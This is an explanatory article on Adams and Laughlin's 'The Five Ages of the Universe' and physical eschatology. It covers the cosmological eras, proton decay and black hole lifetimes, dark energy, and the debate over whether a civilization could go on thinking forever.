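# Adams and Laughlin's "The Five Ages of the Universe" and the physical limits on long-lived civilizations

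## What are the five ages of the universe?

*The Five Ages of the Universe* is a 1999 popular science book by the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Greg Laughlin. It follows the universe from the Big Bang to more than 10^100 years into the future and divides that history into five eras, according to what the universe mostly contains and where its energy comes from. The present falls in the second era, the age of stars. Dead stars dominate the third era and black holes the fourth. In the fifth, the Dark Era, almost nothing remains but thinly spread particles and radiation. The book grew out of a technical article, "A Dying Universe", which Adams and Laughlin published in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in April 1997. Both works belong to physical eschatology, which uses known physics to study the far future of the universe and its contents.

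Adams taught physics at the University of Michigan, and Laughlin worked with him there as a postdoctoral researcher before moving to Berkeley. They began studying the far future in 1995, according to an interview with Adams in The Christian Science Monitor, *An astrophysicist looks a few trillion years down the road*. The university was then planning a theme semester for the winter of 1996 called "Death, Extinction, and the Future of Humanity", to which Adams contributed a course on the death of the universe. In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin trace the whole paper to that course.

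Several physicists had studied the far future of the universe before Adams and Laughlin. Martin Rees worked out in 1969 how a universe that stops expanding would collapse, Jamal Islam described in 1977 the long decline of one that never stops, and Freeman Dyson's *Time Without End* (1979) examined what life could do in such a universe. Milan Ćirković's 2002 guide to the literature, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, credits Rees with bringing the word "eschatology" into astrophysics, and Adams and Laughlin with applying "physical eschatology" to the entire field. Adams and Laughlin complained that little of the older work rested on rigorous calculation. For instance, nobody had calculated how the smallest stars evolve to the end of their lives until they did so with Peter Bodenheimer.

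### A clock that runs in powers of ten

Adams and Laughlin count time by its logarithm. If t is the time since the Big Bang, then

η = log10(t / 1 year),

and each whole-number value of η is a "cosmological decade". Ten billion years is 10^10 years, so the universe is now in decade 10. One year after the Big Bang is decade 0, and anything earlier has a negative number, down to about −50 at the Planck time, the earliest moment that known physics can describe. Each step to the next decade takes nine times as long as all the time before it. Going from decade 14 to decade 15 takes 900 trillion years.

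The subject needs a logarithmic clock because its events occur on very different timescales. The first helium formed within minutes of the Big Bang, around decade −5, and the last ordinary stars will fade around decade 14. On a linear chart of that span one kilometre long, the minutes in which helium formed would take up less than the width of a proton. A logarithmic chart shows both events clearly. It also makes black hole lifetimes easier to compare. A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, so the lifetimes range over dozens of powers of ten, but each factor of ten in mass adds only three decades on the clock.

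Counting time in cosmological decades can also mislead. The University of Michigan press release that announced the work, *Physics offers glimpse into the universe’s dark era* (1997), places humanity at the "mid-point" of the age of stars. That is right in decades, since the age runs from decade 6 to decade 14, but only about a ten-thousandth of its years have passed. Adams (2013), in the Santa Cruz lecture *how studying the future evolution of the Cosmos affects our understanding*, estimates that 0.1 percent of all stellar evolution has happened so far.

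### The eras and what powers them

The list of eras is largely a list of energy supplies, which can be understood through two terms from thermodynamics, entropy and free energy. Entropy measures disorder, or roughly how many arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from outside. It does not decrease in an isolated system. Free energy is energy that can still do work, unlike heat at the temperature of the surroundings. A hot star under a cold sky holds free energy because heat flowing from the star to the sky can drive an engine or sustain a plant. Once everything has reached the same temperature, the energy still exists but can no longer do work.

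The book presents cosmic history as a contest between gravity, which pulls matter together, and entropy, which spreads it out. In the Sun, for example, gravity would crush the gas into a black hole a few kilometres across if fusion did not maintain the pressure. With no gravity to hold it, the gas would drift apart until the Sun was 100 million times its present size.

The dates of the eras differ slightly between sources. The table compares them in the 1997 article, the book's introduction (which its publisher, Simon & Schuster, has put online) and the 2013 lecture, with all dates in cosmological decades.

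| Era | Article, 1997 | Book, 1999 | Lecture, 2013 | What dominates | Main source of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primordial ("Radiation Dominated" in the article) | below 4 | −50 to 5 | below 6 | Radiation and hot gas | Heat of the Big Bang |
| Stelliferous | 6 to 14 | 6 to 14 | 6 to 14 | Stars | Nuclear fusion |
| Degenerate | 15 to 37 | 15 to 39 | 14 to 40 | White dwarfs, brown dwarfs, neutron stars | Dark matter annihilation, then proton decay |
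| Black Hole | 38 to 100 | 40 to 100 | 40 to 100 | Black holes | Hawking radiation |
| Dark | above 100 | above 101 | above 100 | Photons, neutrinos, electrons, positrons | Rare particle annihilation |

Moving the end of the Degenerate Era from decade 37 to decade 40 multiplies the date by a thousand. The revision is less serious than it sounds because the date depends on the lifetime of the proton, which nobody has measured, and Adams and Laughlin warn that all their time scales are approximate.

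The Primordial Era is the time before stars. Radiation held most of the energy until about 10,000 years after the Big Bang, by the book's dating, when matter overtook it. Atoms formed soon afterwards, and gravity could begin to gather the gas into clumps.

In the Stelliferous ("star-filled") Era, most of the energy comes from fusion inside stars. The most common stars are red dwarfs, which have less than half the Sun's mass and burn their hydrogen so slowly that some will still shine ten trillion years from now. The era ends when galaxies run out of gas for new stars and the last red dwarfs fade.

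After that, most of what remains is degenerate remnants, which need no fusion fuel to hold themselves up against gravity. Quantum mechanics forbids electrons to share the same state, so very dense matter exerts a pressure that resists gravity even when it is cold. This pressure supports white dwarfs, the compact cores that stars like the Sun leave behind, and brown dwarfs, balls of hydrogen too light ever to have ignited. In neutron stars, the collapsed cores of heavier stars, neutrons provide the pressure instead.

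White dwarfs should sweep up particles of dark matter, the unseen mass that surrounds galaxies, and these particles should destroy one another inside the star. Adams and Laughlin calculate that this would keep a white dwarf shining at about a trillionth of the Sun's brightness, or some 400 trillion watts. Two brown dwarfs should also occasionally collide and form a small new star, but the sources disagree about how often. In the University of Michigan release, Laughlin gives a rate of one collision every quadrillion years in a galaxy like the Milky Way, whereas according to the book a few such stars would be shining at any given time. Both can hardly be right, because a star of this kind lasts only trillions of years, so at Laughlin's rate the galaxy would usually have none.

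On this account, the remnants end through proton decay, the breakdown of protons into lighter particles. Theories that unify the forces of nature predict this decay, but no experiment has observed it. Joseph Silk's review of the book in Physics Today (2000) gives a minimum proton lifetime of 10^32 years, while Adams and Laughlin use 10^37 years as a representative value. A white dwarf heated only by the decay of its own protons would emit about 400 watts. A hundred billion of them, a galaxy's worth, would emit about 40 trillion watts, about twice the power humanity uses today.

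Black holes are then the only large objects left. They should lose mass too, through Hawking radiation, a faint thermal glow that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. In Silk's description, pairs of very short-lived particles constantly appear in empty space. Near a black hole, gravity can pull a pair apart, so that one particle escapes and the hole loses a little mass. According to Adams, a black hole of one solar mass lasts until decade 65, one of a million solar masses until decade 83, and one with the mass of a galaxy until decade 98. The order of the third and fourth eras therefore depends on proton decay. If protons do not decay in the simplest way that theory allows, white dwarfs could outlast most black holes.

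In the Dark Era, an electron and a positron (its antimatter counterpart) will occasionally meet, orbit each other and annihilate. Adams and Laughlin suspect that the era looks so empty partly because it is so hard to extrapolate that far into the future. The book also considers more eventful endings. The Christian Science Monitor's *The five ages of the universe* (1999) mentions Adams and Laughlin's suggestion that new universes could emerge from this one.

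### What the forecast takes for granted

Adams and Laughlin assume that the laws of physics stay constant from decade 10 to decade 100, which they call an "article of faith". They support this by pointing out that the laws seem to have held from the Planck time (decade −50) until now (decade 10). They also assume that all the relevant physics is already known, though they expect to be corrected.

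This defence looks weaker when time is measured in years rather than logarithmic decades. Sixty decades of constant laws seem a fair basis for projecting another ninety, but in years the universe's whole past is one part in 10^90 of the time over which the laws have to hold. A drift far too slow to notice in ten billion years would have ample time to matter. Adams seems to have come to a similar view. In the 2013 lecture, he said that experiments support constant laws up to about decade 15, added that there is "a lot of real estate at later times", and asked the audience at what point such forecasting stops being science.

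The largest physical uncertainty in 1997 was the cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy. It is a constant energy density of empty space that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Matter thins out as space grows and this energy does not, so even a minute amount eventually dominates. Adams and Laughlin calculated that a vacuum energy of only 10^-40 of today's matter density would dominate by decade 30. Distant galaxies would then pass out of one another's reach. They treated this as a possibility because nobody knew whether the constant was zero. Supernova surveys began to settle the question in 1998, and in 2002 Ćirković reported that cosmologists were converging on a model in which dark energy makes up about 70 percent of the universe's total energy density.

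"Heat death" has two meanings. In classical heat death, a nineteenth-century idea, everything reaches one constant temperature and no engine can run. Adams and Laughlin argue that an expanding universe avoids this because its temperature keeps falling, though the argument fails if a cosmological constant sets a minimum temperature. They use "cosmological heat death" for a different condition, in which the universe keeps expanding and cooling but nothing in it produces any more entropy. In a region that grows with the expansion, and so always holds the same matter, entropy levels off and no further work is possible.

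Stars, remnants and black holes keep producing entropy until about decade 100 (10^100 years), so cosmological heat death cannot come before the Dark Era. Whether it comes then depends on how the universe expands. If space is flat and has no vacuum energy, larger and larger clumps of matter could keep collapsing into black holes, and free energy might never run out. If there is vacuum energy, each region has only a finite amount of energy available, and Adams and Laughlin left open whether heat death occurs in that case.

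Adams and Laughlin's article closes with what they call a Copernican Time Principle. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of space, and they similarly propose that the present has no special place in time and that interesting things can go on happening at ever lower levels of energy. They offer this as a point of view, and their calculations don't prove it. The large differences between the eras in their own timeline give some reason to doubt it. In 2013 Adams himself observed that life of the familiar kind is more likely in some epochs than in others, perhaps between decades 6 and 30, and asked how valid or useful the principle is.

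Although the article came out of a course on the future of humanity, it leaves out the question of life, which the book discusses. Adams told The Christian Science Monitor that life like Earth's could arise several times in the next few trillion years if suitable planets orbit red dwarfs. The book's later chapters draw on an idea of Dyson's to speculate about much stranger and slower forms of life in the cold.

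### How reviewers received the book

Most reviewers liked the book, though they disagreed about how much speculation readers would tolerate. Kirkus Reviews highly recommended it. Publishers Weekly (1999) called its approach disciplined but predicted that many readers would tire of the speculation well before the end. Silk found the book's novelty in its last pages, which suggest that a future change of state in empty space could create new universes.

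An astronomer at the University of Sussex gave the harshest verdict in The Independent's *Whistle-stop tour of the Universe* (1999), calling the book "workmanlike", its prose pedestrian and the publisher's hype nauseating. Simon & Schuster still advertises it as "the only biography of the universe you will ever need". He also complained that Adams and Laughlin describe how another star might capture the Earth and so save life on Earth from the death of the Sun, but do not ask whether anything would survive the exchange, which involves some 6,500 years of close encounters with both stars.

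Specialists were more favorable. Ćirković counts the 1997 article among the landmark papers of the field and calls the book a beautiful popular account of it. The book has since been read by people who think about humanity's long-run prospects, including the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends it in Five Books' *Books by Fred Adams*.

Neil de Grasse Tyson (1999) reviewed the book for *Scientific American* in *An Armchair Journey to the End of Time*. He enjoyed it, and wrote in the text reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks that the part on the age of stars will hold up longest, because people discovered and tested the laws of physics during that age. He warned that if new laws are discovered, many of the other predictions, perhaps most, will fail.

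## What ends each age, and which dates have changed?

Tyson expected the forecast for the age of stars to hold up longest, and its end date, decade 14 (about 10^14 years), has not changed so far. The later boundaries depend on less certain physics. The largest correction since 1997 concerns the expansion of space, and it affects what happens within the eras more than their dates.

### The last stars

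A star's lifetime is roughly its fuel divided by the rate at which it burns that fuel. Fuel grows in proportion to mass, but brightness grows much faster, so small stars last longest. For these, Adams and Laughlin use

lifetime ≈ 10^10 years × (M / M☉)^−α,

where M☉ is the mass of the Sun and α lies between 3 and 4. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass should therefore last 10^13 to 10^14 years, and their detailed models favour the lower figure. The smallest star that can burn hydrogen, at 0.08 solar masses, is 90 percent helium after about 11 trillion years. Below a quarter of a solar mass, the gas also churns all the way from the centre to the surface, so the star can burn its whole supply of hydrogen. The Sun can burn only the part near its core.

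The age of stars also depends on the supply of gas for new stars. A typical spiral galaxy would use up its present gas in 5 to 15 billion years if it kept forming stars at today's rate. If the rate falls in proportion to the remaining gas, the supply shrinks exponentially, and going from 10^10 solar masses to one takes 23 times as long (23 is the natural logarithm of 10^10), or 120 to 350 billion years. Gas returned by dying stars extends this by a factor of three or four, and gas falling in from outside adds at most a factor of two, for a total of one to three trillion years, in decade 12. Adams and Laughlin give decades 12 to 14 because star formation may slow down faster than the gas runs out. They call it a coincidence that the gas runs out at about the same time as the longest-lived stars burn out.

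Each generation of stars leaves behind more heavy elements, which affect how long later stars live. A moderate amount lengthens stars' lives by trapping their heat, but the amount that Adams and Laughlin expect after a trillion years would shorten them again. That amount might also allow objects of only 0.04 solar masses to burn hydrogen beneath clouds of ice, with surfaces at the freezing point of water.

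### The galaxy comes apart

Stars in a galaxy almost never collide, but they pull on one another in passing. Over many encounters, some stars gain enough speed to escape. The time it takes for these small pulls to reshuffle the stars' orbits is

t = (R / v) × N / (12 ln(N/2)),

where R is the size of the galaxy, v the typical random speed of its stars and N their number. With a size of about 33,000 light-years, a speed of 40 kilometres per second and 10^11 stars, t comes to about 10^17 years. Escape takes about a hundred times longer, which gives 10^19 years. Planets come loose much earlier. A passing star should detach a planet at the Earth's distance from its star after about 10^15 years.

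By contrast, gravitational waves drain energy from the orbits, so stars sink towards the centre. This takes about 10^24 years, by which time most stars have escaped. Adams and Laughlin very roughly estimate that 1 to 10 percent end up in the central black hole, which grows to between 10^9 and 10^10 solar masses. The dark matter halo should delay the stars' escape somewhat.

Their article also supports the book where it conflicts with the press release over brown dwarf collisions. It gives one collision per hundred billion years in a galaxy like the Milky Way, assuming about 10^11 brown dwarfs. The resulting stars last about 25 trillion years, so around a hundred would be shining at once, as the book states.

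The break-up also cuts short the best energy supply of the Degenerate Era. The dark matter that white dwarfs capture would keep their surfaces at 63 K, and the halo could sustain this until decade 25, but most white dwarfs leave the halo around decade 19 or 20. This supply may not exist, because underground detectors have found no dark matter particles of the kind Adams and Laughlin assumed. The limits are now so strict that nearly all such particles would pass straight through a white dwarf.

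### How long do protons last?

In the simplest theories that unify the forces, a very heavy particle can turn a proton's quarks into lighter particles, for example a positron and a pion (a short-lived particle that soon becomes light). The heavier this go-between, the rarer the decay:

lifetime ≈ 10^37 years × (M_X / 10^16 GeV)^4.

M_X is the mass of the particle that mediates proton decay; a proton's own mass is about 1 GeV. An M_X of 10^16 GeV gives Adams and Laughlin's representative proton lifetime of 10^37 years, and the Planck mass, 10^19 GeV, would give 10^49 years. Because the lifetime scales as the fourth power of M_X, a tenfold uncertainty in that mass changes the date when the era ends by a factor of 10,000.

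A white dwarf contains about 10^57 protons and neutrons, so at this rate about 10^20 of them decay each year, or about three trillion per second. Each decay releases about 1 GeV. Neutrinos carry off roughly a third of this energy, and the surface, at a temperature of 0.06 K, radiates the rest as about 400 watts of heat.

As a white dwarf loses mass, it swells, and its carbon breaks down into helium and finally hydrogen. At about the mass of Jupiter, ordinary forces between atoms replace quantum pressure in supporting it. After 21 proton lifetimes, or 2 × 10^38 years, only a billionth of its particles remain. By then it is transparent to its own heat, and Adams and Laughlin no longer count it as a star. The book's boundary at decade 39 therefore fits the calculation better than the article's boundary at decade 37.

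Experimenters cannot wait 10^37 years for one proton to decay, so they watch a great many at once. They use Super-Kamiokande, a tank of very pure water under a mountain in Japan, to look for the flash of light that a decay would produce. *Search for proton decay via p→e⁺π⁰ and p→μ⁺π⁰* (2020) reported that the lifetime for decay into a positron and a pion exceeds 2.4 × 10^34 years. The data were equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for a year, or about 10^35 proton-years.

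Other forms of decay are harder to detect. *Search for nucleon decay via p→νπ⁺ and n→νπ⁰* (2025), which uses all the detector's pure-water data, found no signal either, but its limit for decay into a neutrino and a pion is only 3.5 × 10^32 years. If protons mostly decay that way, the lower bound on their lifetime has risen little since Silk quoted 10^32 years in 2000.

None of this rules out a proton lifetime of 10^37 years, which is still about 400 times the best lower limit. Hyper-Kamiokande, a successor with about eight times as much usable water, is under construction in Japan, and its builders aim to start it in 2028. It should be sensitive to proton lifetimes of up to about 10^35 years. If it detects a decay, the white dwarfs would end sooner than the timeline gives, by a factor of 100 or more. Another null result would leave the timeline unchanged.

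Protons may decay only by slower routes. Adams and Laughlin estimate a lifetime of about 10^101 years if the decay requires two particles in the same nucleus to react, and 10^165 years for a third-order version. Decay through microscopic black holes, which some theories of quantum gravity allow, could take from 10^46 to 10^169 years. In most of these cases the Degenerate Era would not end before the Black Hole Era begins, and with a proton lifetime of 10^101 years, white dwarfs would outlast nearly all the giant black holes.

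If protons never decay, white dwarfs remain until fusion changes them. Even in cold, dense matter, nuclei occasionally tunnel through the electrical barrier between them and fuse. The astrophysicist Matthew Caplan estimates that this takes 10^1100 years.

### Black holes and the missing factor of 200

The temperature of a black hole is inversely proportional to its mass. Its surface area grows with the square of the mass, and radiated power goes as area times the fourth power of temperature, so the power falls as 1/M². Dividing the hole's energy by that power gives a lifetime proportional to M³. In the version that Adams and Laughlin use,

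lifetime = (2560π / g*) × G²M³ / (ħc⁴),

where G is the gravitational constant, ħ the reduced Planck constant, c the speed of light and g* a count of the kinds of particle that the hole can emit. For one solar mass they arrive at 10^65 years. The usual textbook figure is 2 × 10^67, some 200 times longer.

Most of the difference comes from g*. A lifetime of 10^65 years requires g* to be about 100, roughly the count for all known kinds of particle. Only a very small, hot black hole could emit them all. A black hole of one solar mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 K, far too cold to emit anything with appreciable mass. The textbook figure includes only light, for which g* is 2, and this accounts for a factor of 50. The remaining factor of four comes from the constant at the front of the formula.

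The larger black holes are also cold, so their lifetimes need the same correction, which gives about 2 × 10^85 years for a million solar masses and 2 × 10^100 years for 10^11 solar masses. The date of 10^100 years for the end of the era still holds, but only for the largest black holes. The central black holes of 10^9 to 10^10 solar masses that Adams and Laughlin expect galaxies to leave behind would evaporate by about 10^97 years.

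### Do white dwarfs evaporate too?

Hawking's calculation applies to objects with an event horizon, a surface that nothing inside can escape. Heino Falcke, Michael Wondrak and Walter van Suijlekom of Radboud University argued in *Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation* (2023) that evaporation doesn't require a horizon. In their account, the uneven pull of gravity can separate the short-lived pairs of particles that appear in empty space, much as a strong electric field can, and some of the particles escape. Any object with mass would then slowly evaporate.

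*An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) calculates how long this would take. The lifetime depends mainly on density ρ and scales as ρ^(−3/2). A neutron star would last about 10^68 years, a heavy white dwarf 3.3 × 10^78 years, and the Moon, if nothing else destroyed it, 3 × 10^89 years.

The university's announcement, *Universe decays faster than thought, but still takes a long time*, compared the figure of 10^78 years with the earlier 10^1100. That comparison holds only if protons are stable. If they decay after 10^37 years, white dwarfs are gone forty cosmological decades (factors of ten in time) before this process could matter, and the 1997 timeline needs no change.

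Other physicists doubt that the process exists. Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023), in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, tested the group's formula on cases with exact answers. A purely magnetic field creates no particles, but the formula gives a negative number, which implies a probability greater than one that empty space stays empty. Hertzberg and Loeb (2023), in *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime*, applied the formula to a universe that contains only a cosmological constant. For the simplest kind of field, it gave a temperature 4.3 times too high and a rate of particle production 52 times too high.

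In *Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"* (2023), Wondrak, van Suijlekom and Falcke answered that their critics had misread the approximation as the first term of a series. Falcke and colleagues later accepted that the approximation fails for magnetic fields, but maintained that it works for electric fields and black holes. McMaken, a physicist who took no part in the work, told Scientific American that the method shows a real effect.

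The white dwarf estimate depends on whether a steady gravitational field behaves like a steady electric one. Boasso, Franchino Viñas and Mazzitelli (2024), in *Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions*, say it does not. A strong electric field can make the state of empty space unstable even if the field never changes. A weak, unchanging gravitational field does not do this, and it cannot supply the energy needed to create a pair. *Complex effective actions and gravitational pair creation* (2024) likewise finds no pair creation in static spacetimes. This objection is more damaging than the magnetic one because a cold white dwarf's gravitational field is very close to the weak, static case. The figure of 10^78 years is best treated as a disputed proposal.

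### What acceleration changes

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the universe's expansion was speeding up. Distant exploding stars were fainter, and so farther away, than they would have been if gravity were slowing the expansion. In Adams and Laughlin's example, a tiny vacuum energy began to dominate the universe only in decade 30, but the amount astronomers have since measured began to dominate about four billion years ago.

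If dark energy is a cosmological constant, distances between unbound galaxies will eventually grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 17 billion years. Light that a galaxy emits after crossing a horizon about 17 billion light-years away can never reach us. A galaxy that is now 50 million light-years away and not bound to ours will reach that horizon once its distance has grown by a factor of 340. That takes just under six 17-billion-year periods, or about 100 billion years. The Milky Way, Andromeda and their small companions will stay bound together, and Adams and Laughlin expect them to merge into one system by decade 11 or 12. All other galaxies will cross the horizon while red dwarfs still have more than 99 percent of their lives ahead of them.

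White dwarfs that escape from the merged galaxy also drift apart as the universe expands, until each is alone inside its own horizon. The 40 trillion watts from a galaxy's worth of remnants would then be divided among separate horizons, each containing a single object that gives off 400 watts.

Acceleration also weakens the most hopeful part of the 1997 forecast, the endless supply of free energy from ever larger black holes. Without vacuum energy, the region that light has had time to cross keeps growing and takes in larger clumps of matter. Adams and Laughlin calculated that a clump entering this region in decade η could form a black hole that lasts until decade 101 + 3η, so new holes would form much faster than old ones evaporated. They admitted that the clumps might settle into diffuse clusters instead of collapsing. This uncertainty matters little with a cosmological constant, because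 no larger clumps come into reach and those that have not yet begun to collapse never will.

### Is dark energy weakening?

All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant, but recent measurements cast some doubt on that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance as a ruler to reconstruct the history of the expansion. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always exactly −1. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands.

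DESI's second set of results, from March 2025, favours a w that was below −1 in the past and is above it now, which would mean dark energy is currently weakening. According to the review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), DESI's results combined with other data favour a changing w over a cosmological constant by up to 4.2 standard deviations. Taken at face value, this means that if dark energy were constant, so large a discrepancy would occur by chance about once in 40,000 trials. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery.

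The result depends heavily on which catalogue of exploding stars is used in the combination, and according to the review, some choices weaken it considerably. The 4.2 figure was based on the Dark Energy Survey's catalogue. It fell to 3.2 when the survey's team recalibrated that catalogue in late 2025. Researchers were still debating the result in August and September 2026, in papers such as *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) and *Is DESI Seeing Dynamical Dark Energy, or a Cosmic Glitch in Gravity?* (2026). The second title raises the possibility that the anomaly lies in gravity instead.

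Even a confirmed weakening would not determine the far future, because DESI measures the past. If dark energy faded to nothing, the expansion would stop accelerating, and the ever larger black holes that Adams and Laughlin described in 1997 would become possible again. If its energy density became negative, it would pull space back together. *The Lifespan of Our Universe* (2025), by Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye, fits a model with such negative energy to the data. In its best fit, the universe collapses at an age of 33 billion years, about 20 billion years from now. That would be during the second of the five ages, before any red dwarf got near the end of its life. But the collapse depends on the model's negative energy, which the measurements do not require.

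Collapse was also considered possible in 1997, but for a different reason. If the universe held enough matter, gravity alone could reverse the expansion. Adams and Laughlin calculated that the universe would be at least 63 billion years old by then. Later measurements found far too little matter for that to happen.

### A sudden end

Empty space may be unstable. If a state of lower energy exists, a bubble of it could form anywhere by quantum tunnelling and spread at nearly the speed of light, changing the constants of physics and destroying everything in its path. Bubbles form at a rate proportional to e^−S, where S measures the barrier between the two states. Adams and Laughlin calculated that S must be above about 532, since otherwise a bubble would probably have reached us already. Plausible values in their simple model ranged from 0.5 to 30,000. Because the rate depends exponentially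 on S, the values above 532 allow an end at any time from tomorrow to cosmological decade 10,000.

The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 made a better estimate possible, because the masses of the Higgs and the top quark largely determine whether the known particles permit such a decay. In 2018, Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated that the decay is possible, and that the vacuum has an expected lifetime of about 10^139 years and a 95 percent chance of lasting more than 10^58 years. If it lasted only 10^58 years, protons would still have time to decay at 10^37 years, but no black hole left by a star would have time to evaporate. The calculation involves energies far beyond any that experiments have reached, and it assumes that no undiscovered particles affect the barrier at those energies.

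## Could a civilization go on thinking forever?

In their book, Adams and Laughlin consider life long after the last ordinary stars are gone. Some of it would still be familiar. Adams told The Christian Science Monitor that a star formed by merging brown dwarfs could warm any planet it captured as it wandered. The book also describes possible life without biochemistry, such as creatures based on networks of black holes.

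Adams and Laughlin borrow Freeman Dyson's rule that, other things being equal, a creature lives and thinks at a rate proportional to its temperature. A thought that takes a human one second at about 300 K would take five seconds on a white dwarf that dark matter keeps at 63 K. On a white dwarf at 0.06 K, warmed only by proton decay, it would take nearly an hour and a half. At 6 × 10^-8 K, the temperature of a black hole of one solar mass, it would take about 160 years.

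Cold creatures also use far less energy, so a fixed supply lasts them longer. Dyson's original question was whether it could last forever.

### Dyson's recipe

In *Time without end*, Dyson starts by asking whether consciousness depends on the substance of a brain or only on its structure. If the substance matters, life will always need warmth and liquid water, and a galaxy's free energy will eventually run out. Dyson assumes that only structure matters, and admits that he does so as an optimist. Life could then move into computers, or into clouds of charged dust like the one in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*.

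Dyson's second assumption is the scaling hypothesis. Suppose someone copies a creature quantum state by quantum state, but multiplies every energy in it, and the temperature of its surroundings, by a factor λ. Dyson assumes that the copy is alive and has the same experiences, at λ times the speed. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible because a system's energies set the pace at which it changes. If every energy is halved, the same sequence of states takes twice as long. No experiment can yet test the hypothesis. It also applies only to copies built this way, since an actual lizard slows down much more steeply than this when it gets cold.

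Subjective time, counted in moments of experience, is then

u = f ∫ T dt, with f = 1 / (300 K × 1 second),

so a creature at 300 K has one moment per second. Dyson also gives each creature a complexity Q, the entropy in bits that it produces per moment. A human body gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which makes Q about 10^23 bits for one person and 10^33 for humanity. Much of that entropy comes from bodily functions that have nothing to do with thinking, so Q is a generous figure for a mind.

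Producing a given amount of entropy costs energy in proportion to temperature, and moments also arrive at a rate proportional to temperature. The power a creature needs is therefore

P = k f Q T²,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A creature at half the temperature has half as many moments per second but needs only a quarter of the power, so each moment costs half as much. If nothing else limited the temperature, a society that cooled at the right pace could have infinitely many moments for a finite amount of energy.

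Waste heat limits how far a civilization can cool. Dyson proves that an object containing N electrons can radiate heat at a rate at most proportional to N × T³. As a creature cools, this limit falls faster than its heat production, which is proportional to T², so below a certain temperature it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. That temperature is about (Q/N) × 10^-12 K. For humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere (10^42), it is 10^-21 K. A society that can't cool any further can't reduce its power use either, so it eventually runs out of energy.

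Dyson's way out is hibernation. A society that is awake for only a fraction g of the time can go on radiating heat while it sleeps, which lowers the limit to g × (Q/N) × 10^-12 K. It can keep cooling as long as it sleeps more and more. Let T and g both fall as t^-p. The rate of experience is proportional to gT and falls as t^-2p, while the average power is proportional to gT² and falls as t^-3p. Over endless time, a quantity that falls as t^-s adds up to an infinite total if s is at most 1, and to a finite total if s is greater than 1. Hence:

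- subjective time is infinite if 2p ≤ 1;
- the energy used is finite if 3p > 1.

Any p above 1/3 and at most 1/2 meets both conditions. In the decelerating universes Dyson considered, the background radiation cools faster than this, so it never warms the hibernating beings.

Dyson picks p = 3/8. Experience then accumulates as t^(1/4), so ten times as much experience takes ten thousand times as long. A society as complex as present humanity would need a total of 6 × 10^30 joules to continue forever. Dyson says the Sun radiates this much energy in eight hours, but at its measured output it takes about four and a half.

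For simplicity, Dyson also assumed that protons never decay. If they last 10^37 years, a society following his schedule would experience roughly 10^25 moments before its matter began to disappear. To continue, it would have to rebuild itself out of something other than atoms.

### Objections that apply to any universe

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, physicists at Case Western Reserve University, circulated a reply, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, in 1999 and published it in 2000. They argue that life cannot be eternal in any expanding universe, with or without a cosmological constant.

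They first argue that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy. Matter thins out as space expands, so the volume that each tonne of mining machinery clears per year would have to grow at least as fast as the age of the universe. Machines using short-range forces cannot do that. Gravity reaches further, but in most universes expansion eventually overcomes it on large scales, and only a finite mass ever falls towards the machine. A collector could gather an infinite amount of radiation only if it began with more mass than the whole visible universe.

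The exception might be the ever larger black holes that Adams and Laughlin described for a flat universe without vacuum energy. Krauss and Starkman expect such holes to swallow the civilizations as well, and point out that a large hole releases its energy too slowly to be much use. A limit on how much energy a civilization can collect prevents it from staying warm forever, but doesn't rule out Dyson's recipe, which needs only a finite store.

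The objection to hibernation is more serious. The sleepers need an alarm clock to wake them, and the clock needs power. It also produces waste heat, so it has its own minimum working temperature. Even a clock that used almost no power would eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it.

Dyson's own hypothesis makes breakdown a worse problem, because it implies that a scaled copy has the same chance of a fatal fault in each subjective moment as the original. However small that chance is, a fatal fault becomes certain over infinitely many moments. To survive, the civilization would have to keep making itself more reliable, but a fixed stock of matter limits how many spare parts it can have.

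Krauss and Starkman also doubt that very cold creatures could get rid of heat as fast as Dyson assumed. His formula fails when the wavelength of the radiation is much larger than the radiator. At 10^-21 K, thermal radiation has wavelengths of around 300 light-years. The radiator would have to be about that large and grow as the society cooled.

### Memory and the cost of forgetting

A computer can produce as little heat per step as one likes if it runs slowly enough and every step can be reversed. But erasing one bit of information at temperature T turns at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit.

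A civilization with finite matter has finite memory, so it must eventually erase something or stop having new thoughts. Krauss and Starkman accept that a mind could rearrange the same data forever, but they do not count that as life.

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so this doesn't refute Dyson. *Universe creation on a computer* gives the general condition that the information processed is limited by the energy spent divided by the temperature at which it is spent, added up over time. This total can be infinite even if the energy is finite, provided the temperature falls towards zero.

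Krauss and Starkman therefore add an argument from quantum mechanics. A finite system has a lowest energy state and a gap between it and the next one. Each irreversible computation gives off heat and leaves the system with less energy, so infinitely many computations would need infinitely many states, spaced ever more closely towards the lowest. They argue that no finite system has such states. Once the temperature is far below the gap, the system is frozen, and although it may still hold memories, it can no longer use them.

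Dyson was pleased with the attack ("It is much more fun to be contradicted than to be ignored"). After two years of argument by email, he concluded in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001) that both sides were right, but about different kinds of life. Digital life, which stores information in discrete states with a fixed gap between them, must freeze, while analog life, which uses continuously varying quantities, may survive.

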